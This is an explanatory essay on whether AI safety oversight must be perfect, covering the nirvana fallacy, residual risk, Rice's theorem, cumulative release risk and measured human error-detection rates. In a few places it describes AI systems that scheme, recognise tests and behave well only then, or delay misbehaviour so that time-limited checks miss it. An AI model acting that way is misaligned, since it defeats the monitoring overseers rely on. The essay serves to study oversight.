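# Must safety oversight catch every hidden danger? Perfect detection, human scrutiny and comparative standards

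## The objection that safety arguments ask for perfection

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking the system or its work to find and correct what could do harm. Either people or other AI systems can do the checking. For example, a developer might test a model before release, read code the model has written, or run a second model that monitors the first and raises an alarm. The checkers look for flaws of any kind, but especially for hidden dangers, which are flaws that could cause serious harm and do not show in ordinary use or testing.

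Some writers on AI safety hold that oversight fails if it can miss even one serious hidden danger. Critics answer that no human institution has ever met that standard. Scientists and engineers rely on checks that miss many problems, and the critics see no reason to hold machines to a higher standard.

The dispute matters in practice because some plans for AI development rely on AI to do part of the safety checking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading proposal in which AI agents take over a growing share of alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Each generation of agents then helps to assess whether the next is safe to deploy. These assessments will contain mistakes, so requiring a flawless one would mean never approving a new system. Accepting assessments that are no worse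 than people's requires knowing how well people do, and whether that is good enough given the stakes.

### The argument from human fallibility

The critics' argument runs as follows.

1. All human checking misses flaws. Referees pass bad papers and code reviewers pass bugs, at rates that researchers have measured in many fields.
2. We accept science and engineering that people have checked in this way, and often trust our lives to them.
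3. So anyone who rejects AI oversight because it misses some flaws applies a double standard, with one rule for people and a stricter one for machines.

Philosophers made a version of this argument before the current debate about oversight. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues worried that critics hold automated decisions to an "unrealistically high standard" of transparency, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision makers are.

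A recent form of the objection concerns hazard detection. Zhou and colleagues built LabSafety Bench, a test of whether AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories, and concluded that current models are unsafe to deploy there because none exceeds 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, calls it arbitrary to dismiss a checker that finds 60 to 70% of hazards when the people in the laboratory also miss many. Suppose a researcher finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant finds 70%. If they miss hazards independently, both will miss the same one only 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3), compared with 20% for the researcher alone. Under the same assumption, if a tired researcher on a night shift finds only half the hazards, adding the assistant cuts the share missed from 50% to 15%.

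The figures are illustrative and assume that the researcher and the assistant miss hazards independently. If the assistant finds only hazards that the researcher would have found anyway, the pair still misses 20%, as the researcher would alone. Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous case and that the researcher has to act on the warnings, but expects an advisory system's errors to stay largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention. Radpour also cites some evidence from medicine that the combination can work, a study in which AI decision support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

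Even so, Radpour's argument applies to fewer cases than it seems to. By Radpour's own account, Zhou and colleagues were particularly worried about AI that designs and runs experiments autonomously. An AI that checks a researcher's work can only increase the number of hazards found, as long as the researcher stays as careful as before. But if the AI replaces the researcher, it misses 30% of hazards, compared with the 20% the researcher would have missed.

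The objection's logic also has a gap. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the transparency version as a series of premises. He does not dispute that AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones, but he disputes the inference that concern about opaque AI is therefore mistaken. Human reasoning is also hidden, he argues, but it is stable, similar from person to person, and safe at least in the sense that it will not lead anyone to turn the universe into paper clips, a stock example of an AI system carrying out an instruction to a ruinous end. AI systems vary a great deal and change fast, so equal transparency need not mean equal danger. Hill asks us to imagine new kinds of humans who evolved as quickly as AI and might be as indifferent to our concerns, and says that we should not entrust our decisions to them either. On his view, a single standard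 applies to everyone, and AI does worse on it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, instead defend a double standard, describing two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

The argument about oversight has the same gap. People accept a checked bridge partly because its designers made few mistakes and the remaining ones can do only limited damage. A critic who shows that human reviewers miss as much as AI reviewers has addressed only the quality of the checking. Hill admits, however, that those who fear catastrophe from AI may be wrong, which would remove much of the difference in danger and weaken his reply.

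### Everything, enough, or as much as someone else

People who argue about oversight often fail to distinguish three claims: that it must catch everything, that it must catch enough for the stakes, and that it must do as well as some comparator. A comparator is a person, process or system whose performance sets the standard.

Few people defend the demand to catch everything in so many words. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, comes close in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion essay that the Deccan Herald reprinted in January 2024. Hunt expects AI to pass very quickly from human-level ability to something far beyond it. Any safety measure will be only probabilistic, he argues, and a system that clever will exploit any hole, however small. He therefore rejects "leaky" solutions altogether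 and calls for a global pause in the development of the most capable models. (The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, on whose work Hunt draws, agrees that solutions can only be probabilistic but told him they may still be better than nothing.)

Hunt asked Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, whether a risk of this size called for essentially perfect solutions. Leike answered that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world", only "good enough" and "not good enough", and that the exact bar depends on how the technology develops. When Hunt asked what would happen if AI took off before anyone had strong solutions, Leike replied, "You already know the answer to this question."

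Leike conceded that safeguards need not be perfect but still held them to a threshold, and his second answer suggests that he thought developers could fail to reach it. He did not say that matching human performance would be enough. He also did not say where the threshold lies, so people could agree with his whole reply and still disagree about whether any existing safeguard meets it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the best-known pessimists about AI, also does not demand perfection. In *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he writes that he is asking neither for provable alignment nor for certainty that an AI will not kill everyone. He would accept a powerful system that carried out one decisive feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He argues that developers are not on course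 to meet even this very low standard, and the observation that nothing is perfect does not answer that argument.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the idea of "enough for the stakes" more exact by counting reliability in nines. Commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, so about 99.99999% of flights, or seven nines, pass without one. For high-stakes uses of AI, Barak wants developers to be able to make a system comply with its specification to any number of nines, perhaps by spending more on safety as the required level rises. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to do this today. He also points out that aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by roughly a factor of a hundred, and that AI developers do not have that long.

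Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming relies on a comparison with human employees. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one argues that certain AI systems are unable to scheme, that is, to covertly and strategically pursue an objective their developers did not intend. In one of its counter-arguments, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the case depends on the assumption that AI systems inside the company will face oversight at least as strong and effective as human employees do. The reviewers object that the company asserted the human baseline without demonstrating it and described the oversight of its AI systems only in the abstract, so both measurements needed for the comparison were missing.

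The three claims can lead to opposite conclusions about the same check. A proofreading program that finds fewer errors than a professional may be good enough for an office memo. A reactor inspection may match the best human inspectors and still be inadequate if they miss too much.

### Demsetz and the nirvana fallacy

Critics who complain of perfectionism have in mind a mistake known as the nirvana fallacy, a term from economics. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) attacked what he called the nirvana approach to public policy, and Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* records that his target was a fellow economist, Kenneth Arrow. Economists who took this approach compared an existing arrangement with an ideal and concluded that it was inefficient because it fell short. But even if free markets invest too little in research by the standard of a textbook ideal, a government programme would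 not necessarily do better, since real legislators and officials would have to run it. Demsetz recommended a "comparative institution approach" instead, in which economists compare the arrangements actually available and judge which copes best.

*Harold Demsetz dissecting the nirvana viewpoint* (Conversable Economist, 2021) reproduces a passage in which Demsetz names three fallacies to which the nirvana approach is prone, and each has a counterpart in oversight. A laboratory commits the "grass greener" fallacy if it rejects an AI checker for missing 30% of hazards and returns to human checking without asking how many hazards people miss. Calling for ten more rounds of testing while ignoring the expense and delay is an example of the "free lunch" fallacy. The "people could be different" fallacy appears in plans that rely on reviewers being as alert at nine in the evening as at nine in the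 morning.

Demsetz wrote that someone comparing real arrangements may use an ideal as a standard, measuring how far each practical alternative diverges from it and choosing the one likely to diverge least. It is therefore legitimate to report that a checker misses 30% of hazards, even though this implicitly compares it with a checker that misses none, but it is a mistake to reject the checker on that finding alone.

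The charge of demanding perfection is fair against a critic who rejects one arrangement for its misses but would fall back on another whose misses are just as bad, or unknown. It is unfair against a critic who has a real alternative in mind, which may be not to build or deploy the system at all. Hunt's alternative is a pause, so he is comparing two courses of action, and the disagreement with him is partly about whether a pause is possible. Yudkowsky, who is no less alarmed, writes that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the danger, because hardware and knowledge keep spreading to everyone else. The charge also fails against a critic who says that every form of oversight now available falls below a tolerable level. Comparing the options by Demsetz's method identifies the best of them, which may still be bad if declining to deploy is not one of the options.

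Anyone who accuses others of demanding perfection has the same duty to compare real alternatives. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that Demsetz's own paper on property rights, published two years before his critique of the nirvana approach, claimed to compare several institutions but analysed only one. Cole calls it a perfect example of that approach. A defender of AI oversight can make a similar mistake by dwelling on the failings of human reviewers while taking the AI's performance on trust.

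### Residual risk

The detection rate is the share of existing flaws that oversight finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses. A reviewer who finds 80% of flaws has a miss rate of 20%. Residual risk is the expected harm from flaws that remain after oversight. Unlike the two rates, it measures danger.

**residual risk = number of flaws × miss rate × harm per missed flaw**

The number of flaws means the number in the work before review. Harm is averaged over the flaws that reviewers miss, which may be worse than the ones they catch. Some invented figures for a software company show how the factors interact.

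| Case | Flaws | Detection rate | Flaws missed | Harm per missed flaw | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the code | 100 | 80% | 20 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| AI writes ten times as much code | 1,000 | 90% | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| People write code for a critical system | 100 | 99% | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Very careful authors, weak review | 10 | 50% | 5 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

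The row with the highest detection rate in the table also has the highest risk, and the row with the lowest rate has the lowest risk. If AI multiplies the amount of code by ten, with the same number of flaws per line, reviewers who go from finding 80% of flaws to finding 90% still leave five times the original risk. They would have to find 98% to bring the risk back to $20,000, and 99.98% for the critical system.

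The number of flaws is a concern because AI systems can produce work faster than people can read it. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case thought review capacity was unlikely to keep up with the volume of AI output. Research on "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at the task, has made progress in limited settings. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using such methods in production, and its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI-generated code and experiments.

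Two research fields with the same miss rate could carry very different risks, because the harm from a missed flaw depends a good deal on whether anyone notices it in time to fix it. Bowkis and colleagues grant that human research also contains undetected errors, and that in most fields later experiments or experience reveal many of them. They doubt that alignment research can count on this, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

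In these terms, demanding that oversight catch everything means demanding a miss rate of zero, the only value at which the other two factors stop mattering. Demanding enough oversight for the stakes means limiting residual risk. Demanding oversight "as good as people" can mean either matching people's miss rate or leaving no more risk than people's work leaves. The reviewers of the AI-written code in the table meet the first standard but not the second.

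## Arguments that anything short of perfect safety fails

Roman Yampolskiy (2022) concludes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that the most anyone can hope for is "safer AI, but ultimately not 100% safe AI", and that this is not safe enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He told Hunt, however, that imperfect safeguards might still be better than nothing.

He claims that nobody can make a sufficiently advanced AI perfectly safe and that anything less is inadequate. A mathematical proof might establish the first claim, but it could not establish the second, because that depends on how much risk of extinction people should accept.

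Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligent system that repeatedly improves itself. He admits that easier cases exist, such as a tic-tac-toe program that programmers can fully verify from its source code. But he expects advancing technology to force people to face the hardest case eventually, and he cites the view that they will get only one chance at it. He also puts the burden of proof on those who think such a system can be controlled, since he knows of nobody who has shown that this is possible even in principle.

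He says less about why imperfect safety would be inadequate. He writes that partial control is probably insufficient in most cases and that society is unlikely to tolerate mistakes from machines, even if they make fewer than people do. If he is right about public opinion, people will be reluctant to accept a standard of human performance, though it could still be the right standard. The point about having one chance is stronger, because nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. But it doesn't justify treating a one-in-a-billion chance of failure like a one-in-two chance, even though both fall short of 100% safety. Rejecting the smaller risk without comparing it with the risks of the alternatives would be the nirvana fallacy.

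*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a preprint, makes a milder demand about evidence. It argues that when a system passes 99.9% of its tests, the 0.1% it failed are more informative than the passes, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures. A developer can meet this demand without perfect test results, by finding out what went wrong in the failed cases and whether any could have led to disaster.

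### The perfection barrier

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, give a different reason why good safety measures may not be good enough. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but not stop her from falling, so handing it over could turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Their argument about AI has the same structure.

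1. A safety failure will happen at some point. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The conclusion is that people should not try to make AI safer. Cappelen and his co-authors present the argument as a puzzle and leave readers to decide which premise to reject.

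An optimist might reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. The "perfection barrier" is one argument against this. According to the argument, preventing damage takes precision that causing it doesn't, and each further gain in precision is harder than the last. If the bullseye covers a tenth of a dartboard, hitting it can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. The argument also relies on the claim that safety measures depend on people and physical devices whose reliability has a practical ceiling. Using AI to improve safety might not help enough, because even if its power to protect kept pace with its power to harm, chance fluctuations would sometimes put harm ahead.

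The dartboard is only an analogy, and some safety measures don't require precision. For example, disconnecting a system from the internet removes many dangerous actions at once. By the argument's own terms, safety must come arbitrarily close to perfection only if the potential harm has no upper limit. If there is a limit, the required reliability may be extremely high, but it levels off short of perfection. (Cappelen and colleagues doubt that extinction is the limit, since an AI could also enslave and torture people.) The barrier also doesn't establish the first premise by itself. If perfection is out of reach, some chance of failure always remains, but that doesn't mean a failure will happen.

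### Rice's theorem

The claim that nobody can guarantee safety has better support in computability theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve. Rice's theorem, from 1953, is that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A semantic property concerns what a program does, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never deletes the user's files" is such a property, whereas "is under 100 lines long" concerns only the program's text, which a computer can easily check.

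The proof builds on an earlier result by Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever on that input. If one could, someone could use it to write a second program that reads any program's code, works out whether that program would stop when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, the second program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible.

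The same reasoning rules out a perfect safety checker.

1. Suppose that a checker can read any program and always answer correctly whether it will ever do some particular harmful thing.
2. Take any program and input for which you would like to know whether the program stops.
3. Write a wrapper that runs the program on that input in isolation and does the harmful thing if the program finishes. The wrapper does nothing else.
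4. The wrapper is harmful exactly when the program inside it stops.
5. The checker's verdict on the wrapper would therefore reveal whether the program stops. Since this would work for every program and input, the checker would do what Turing proved impossible.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider recounts how Alfonseca and colleagues used this kind of proof in 2021 to argue that perfect containment of a superintelligence is impossible.

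Even a single short program can defeat a checker. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example in which the forbidden act is opening a safe. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, says that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test of practical length, but certifying it as safe would mean proving the conjecture. Watching a program can show that it opens the safe, but cannot show that a program that has kept the safe closed so far will always do so.

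### What the unverifiability papers claim

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to alignment. They assume a perfect test of acceptability exists, a function that takes any input and output and returns true or false. They show that even with this test, no program can determine for every AI model whether all its outputs would pass.

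This result does not cover networks that always finish in a fixed number of steps. For those networks, Agarwal (2026) claims in *No Certificate for Alignment* that checking an alignment property over every possible input is NP-hard, meaning no known method handles every case in a practical amount of time. Yao (2025) makes a similar claim about verification in *The Alignment Trap* and says it still holds if the safety requirement tolerates some error.

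Pérez-Acle proves that any fixed rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program must leave out some safe ones. He constructs a safe program that the rulebook must leave out. It searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A reliable rulebook can never certify this program, because the program would then open the safe and be unsafe. The program therefore never finds a certificate and never opens the safe.

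*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is mainly about systems that rewrite their own code. It argues that no algorithm can tell in advance, for every such system, whether a safe version will still be safe after the next rewrite. It also argues that a second AI supervising the first could not guarantee this, because it would have to be just as general to understand everything the first might do. It would then need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end.

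Melo and colleagues published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*. The papers by Agarwal, Yao, Pérez-Acle and Gumbau Mezquita are preprints with no journal named, and Yao says a computer check of the core theorems is still in progress. Nobody disputes the classical theorems behind these papers, but it is an open question how well their assumptions fit the systems that people actually build.

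Rice's theorem and related theorems concern methods that must give the right answer in every case. They do not show that any particular AI system is unsafe, or that its developers could never prove it safe. Gumbau Mezquita grants that someone could verify one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though the search might be impossibly long. He also calls it an empirical question whether a deployed system ever fails in a way that its checkers miss. In another preprint, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) likewise points out that the hardness results describe the worst case and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

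Gumbau Mezquita's claim that only narrow AI can keep a permanent safety certificate also depends on an unusual definition. He calls a system narrow once the function it computes stops changing. By that definition, a model with fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training) is narrow even if it can write software, prove theorems and run a business. A developer who freezes a model and examines each new version before release can avoid having to predict rewrites, but must still wait for every check and do each one well.

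Yao's premises require something close to perfection. Yao counts a system as safe only if there is proof that no possible input leads to catastrophe, and assumes that society's tolerance for catastrophic error shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more capable. One of the paper's definitions allows no failures at all, because a "robustly safe" system must avoid catastrophe on every input and on every slight variation of it.

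### What a checker can still guarantee

Melo and colleagues do not conclude that safe AI is impossible, but they want developers to build systems whose safety follows from their design instead of trying to certify arbitrary systems. Developers could produce an unlimited number of systems with guarantees by starting with components that have proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. Another of their designs tests each answer a model gives and returns a safe default if the answer is unacceptable. This works for any model that always finishes its computation, but the guarantee is only as good as the test, and they say that writing the test is the main practical difficulty.

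Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to machines that finish does not give a guarantee for every finite machine a system might turn itself into. This objection is compatible with Melo and colleagues' proposal to guarantee particular systems that developers have built from approved parts.

Software engineers already use checkers that are not designed to decide every case. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a verifier that protects the core of an operating system by admitting an extension program only if it can prove the program safe. It rejects all others, including some safe ones. A checker like this can be completely reliable about what it admits because it can reject anything it cannot prove safe.

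Exhaustive checking is rarely realistic. A text of only 40 characters, at eight bits each, has about 10⁹⁶ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Analyzing a program also can't always replace running it. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run for a set number of steps, a checker that is always right must take roughly that many steps on some of them.

Testing a sample of cases can still put a limit on how often a system is likely to fail. If a developer draws 3,000 test cases at random from the situations in which a system will work, and the system passes them all, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one case in 1,000. A system with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. The calculation doesn't apply if real use differs from the tests, or if the system can recognise a test and behaves well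 only then.

Pérez-Acle also measured how often a time-limited test misses unsafe programs. He generated 2.2 million random programs, ran each for a limited number of steps and passed any that had not opened the safe by then. Of the programs whose status he could settle, about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". The result is reassuring about accidental flaws but not about scheming AIs, which, unlike random programs, might deliberately delay their misbehaviour.

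Haider agrees with Yampolskiy that complete control of superintelligence is impossible, but they disagree about how much safety is enough. Haider argues that researchers should give up on absolute control and work on keeping the error rate small.

### How small risks accumulate

A small error rate that is tolerable once may not be tolerable when developers take the same risk repeatedly. Großmann warns that rare failures can accumulate into substantial risk at large scale, and Cappelen and colleagues say the same about a long series of AI incidents.

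Suppose that each release of an AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe so complete that no further releases follow. The chance of catastrophe within 100 releases is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Within 1,000 releases, it rises to about 63%.

Now suppose each release is half as risky as the one before, so the risks are 0.1%, 0.05%, 0.025% and so on. These risks never add up to more than 0.2%, however many releases follow, and the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed their sum. The table shows both cases, along with one in which the risk falls more slowly.

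| Risk of each release | 10 releases | 100 releases | 1,000 releases | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every time | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% divided by the release number | 0.29% | 0.52% | 0.75% | 100% |
| Half the previous risk, starting at 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

In the middle row, the risk per release falls towards zero, but catastrophe is still certain in an unlimited series because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The sum grows so slowly that the chance of catastrophe would reach 50% only after more than 10³⁰⁰ releases.

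The general rule is simple. Call the risks of successive releases p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and suppose that they are independent and each below 1. The chance of surviving the first n releases is

**(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

Over an unlimited series, the chance of survival stays above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

Because 1 − p is never greater than e⁻ᵖ, the chance of surviving n releases is at most e raised to the power −(p₁ + … + pₙ), which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, then after some release the remaining risks add up to less than one half, so the chance of surviving all of those is more than one half. Only finitely many releases come before that point, and each leaves some chance of survival, so the chance of surviving every release, which is the product of all these chances, is above zero.

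Real releases are not independent, because they may share a flaw. Suppose the only danger is a 0.1% chance that the whole approach has a flaw that would cause a catastrophe at the first release. Then the total risk is 0.1% no matter how many releases follow. The rule still holds if each p is the chance of catastrophe at that release given that none has happened before.

Part of the case for perfection still holds. If every release carries at least some fixed risk, however small, the sum of the risks is infinite and an endless series of releases is certain to end in catastrophe. A permanent limit on the reliability of people and devices, such as Cappelen and his co-authors describe, could therefore justify their premise that a failure will happen, if the releases never stop. But the number of releases is always finite, and if the minimum risk is one in a billion per release, 1,000 releases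 at that minimum carry a total risk of about one in a million.

The arithmetic also assumes that the first failure is a catastrophe that ends the series. If people can survive a failure and repair the damage, the sum of the risks is the expected number of failures, and a few failures over a long series may be acceptable.

Keeping the total risk low over a long series therefore requires either reducing the risk fast enough or limiting the number of trials, but it doesn't require zero risk at any step. Halving the risk with each release is more than necessary and soon becomes very difficult, since the twentieth release would have to be more than 500,000 times as safe as the first. Barak says aviation took 50 years to become a hundred times safer, and halving would require that gain in seven steps. Dividing the initial 0.1% by the square of the release number would keep the total below 0.17%,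 and the twentieth release would need to be only 400 times as safe as the first. If even that is too hard, the developer can stop early. At a constant risk of 0.1%, ten releases keep the total just under 1%. But the limit has to cover all developers' releases together. If ten developers each make ten releases, that makes 100 trials, and the chance of catastrophe is back to 9.5%.

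## How much human scrutiny catches in science and engineering

The argument from human fallibility assumes that all human checking misses flaws, and researchers have tested this premise in several fields. Counting the flaws that reviewers find is easy, but calculating a detection rate also requires knowing the total number of flaws. Some researchers plant the flaws themselves, a method that can also test AI oversight. Others rely on authors who admit their mistakes, on faults that appear later, or on a list compiled by many readers. The measured rate depends heavily on the method.

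### Errors planted in manuscripts

In peer review, a journal asks outside experts to assess a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. Godlee and two colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish. They sent the altered paper to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Smith, then editor of the BMJ, reported in *Peer review* (1997) that nobody found more than five and that 16% found none.

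The experiment also tested two popular reforms: hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and requiring some to sign their reports. Neither affected the number of weaknesses found. Hiding the names may have made reviewers more lenient, since it roughly halved the odds that they recommended rejection.

Baxt and colleagues, also in 1998, wrote a fictitious report of a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 replied. Those who replied missed about two thirds of the major errors, and about two thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. The 15 who recommended publication found 17% of the major errors, while those who recommended rejection found 39%.

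*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes the largest of these experiments, which involved 607 BMJ reviewers and three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. They found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest.

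Between the first and second papers, some reviewers attended a workshop or worked through a training package. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the same trial, found that the two trained groups then caught 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 for untrained reviewers. This advantage had disappeared six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of four trials with 616 reviewers, likewise found that training did not affect report quality, although the trials disagreed and the combined estimate was imprecise.

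In the 2004 report, untrained reviewers found about two of the nine major errors in a paper, but 76% of them still recommended rejecting it. One serious error can be reason enough to reject a paper. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of finding each error, the probability of finding at least one of the nine is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96%. If the paper contains only one error, the probability is 30%, which is the relevant figure for a single hidden danger in otherwise sound work.

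Godlee's reviewers did somewhat worse than this kind of calculation predicts. If each reviewer had a 25% chance of finding each of the eight weaknesses, only 10% should have found none, but 16% found none, probably because some reviewers were much less thorough than others.

### Errors that nobody planted

Real papers contain errors too, and readers may find these harder to notice. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published study of stem-cell treatment for heart failure. A discrepancy meant statements that could not both be true. For example, the study reported 18.1% of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient accounts for 0.5%.

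The researchers already knew of 37 discrepancies from a long analysis of the paper, and the readers found two more. On average, a reader found 4.7% of the 39, and 62% of readers found none. Even the most noticeable discrepancy was missed by 82% of readers. No reader noticed that the figures implied a patient had a negative score on a heart-failure severity scale that has no negative values.

Half of the readers were medical students, but the typical non-student also found nothing. A bigger reservation is that many readers didn't do what the researchers had asked. Only 30% said afterwards that they had looked for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables, while many others had been considering what the results meant. Readers typically spent 20 minutes on the paper, and those who spent longer tended to find more.

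More committed readers catch more. For *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 trial reports, typically spending 23 minutes on each, and a senior scientist checked their findings. The four agreed on 479 discrepancies, of which 62% had been noticed by only one of the three and 14% by all three. These figures imply that each of the three found 46% of the total on average.

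That is about ten times the rate of Cole's readers, but the two rates have different denominators. The 46% is a share of the discrepancies this group found between them. It leaves out any that all four missed, so it overestimates their detection rate unless they found everything. Cole's list, by contrast, came mostly from prolonged study of a single paper that the researchers knew to be full of problems.

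*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of ordinary peer review in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real randomised trials. This is closer to the results with planted errors than to Cole's, perhaps because reviewers normally judge how well a paper describes its methods, as they did here, but don't usually check whether its percentages are arithmetically possible.

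### Software inspection

Software engineers have a more formal tradition of reading each other's work. In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM published a method for inspecting designs and code. A trained moderator leads a team that typically includes the designer, the programmer and a tester. Each member studies the material beforehand, and then they meet for no more than about two hours. One of them talks through the code while everyone looks for errors, but they do not discuss how to fix them. The programmer then makes the corrections, and the moderator checks that they are complete.

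Fagan reported that inspectors of a program at the insurer Aetna found 38 errors per thousand lines of code. Later testing found another eight per thousand, so inspection caught 82% of the known total. Nobody found any more in the acceptance test or the first six months of use. The 82% figure leaves out errors that no user had triggered by then, but six months without a failure suggests that few serious ones remained in the parts people were using.

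Controlled experiments on individual readers have produced lower figures. Glenford Myers (1978) had 59 experienced professionals use several methods to look for errors in a short program known to contain 15. On average they found about a third. Reading the code in a group worked about as well as running the program, and pairs who worked separately and then pooled their findings got the best results for the effort. Basili and Selby (1987) found that professional programmers caught more faults by careful reading than by either of two kinds of testing.

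Most companies now use a lighter process in which one or two colleagues read each change before it goes into the product. In a 2013 study, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The average developer found about a third of them, and nobody found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably better, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

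What reviewers catch depends partly on what they are looking for. In an experiment with 150 developers, Braz and colleagues (2022) found that asking them to pay attention to security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no clear further gain. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that programmers at Microsoft said the main reason for code review was to find defects, but only about one in seven review comments concerned a defect. Many of the others suggested ways to make the code clearer.

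### Errors in mathematics

Mathematics has a stricter standard of correctness than most fields, because a valid proof settles the question and an expert can in principle check every step. Referees still miss errors, and some go unnoticed for years. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem linking two ways of describing shapes in higher dimensions. Carlos Simpson produced a counterexample in 1998 but could not find the mistake in the proof. Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in the meantime, continued to believe the theorem until 2013.

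Nobody has measured what share of errors mathematical referees catch, partly because corrections leave few traces. Castillo-Ramirez, a working mathematician, writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026) that published papers often contain mistakes, from a missing hypothesis to a theorem that is false as stated. Specialists tend to know about these mistakes, but the papers usually go uncorrected.

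For some results, mathematicians now use a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. One example is the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. Twelve referees worked on it for several years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right, but they could not check all of its computer calculations. Hales and a large team then rewrote the whole argument for proof assistants, and finished in 2014.

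A proof assistant does not get tired and cannot be swayed by an author's reputation. If its core program works correctly, it will not accept an invalid step. People still have to confirm that the definitions and the theorem mean what the author intended, because a computer can verify a valid proof of the wrong statement. The method also takes a lot of work, and most published mathematics has never been checked this way.

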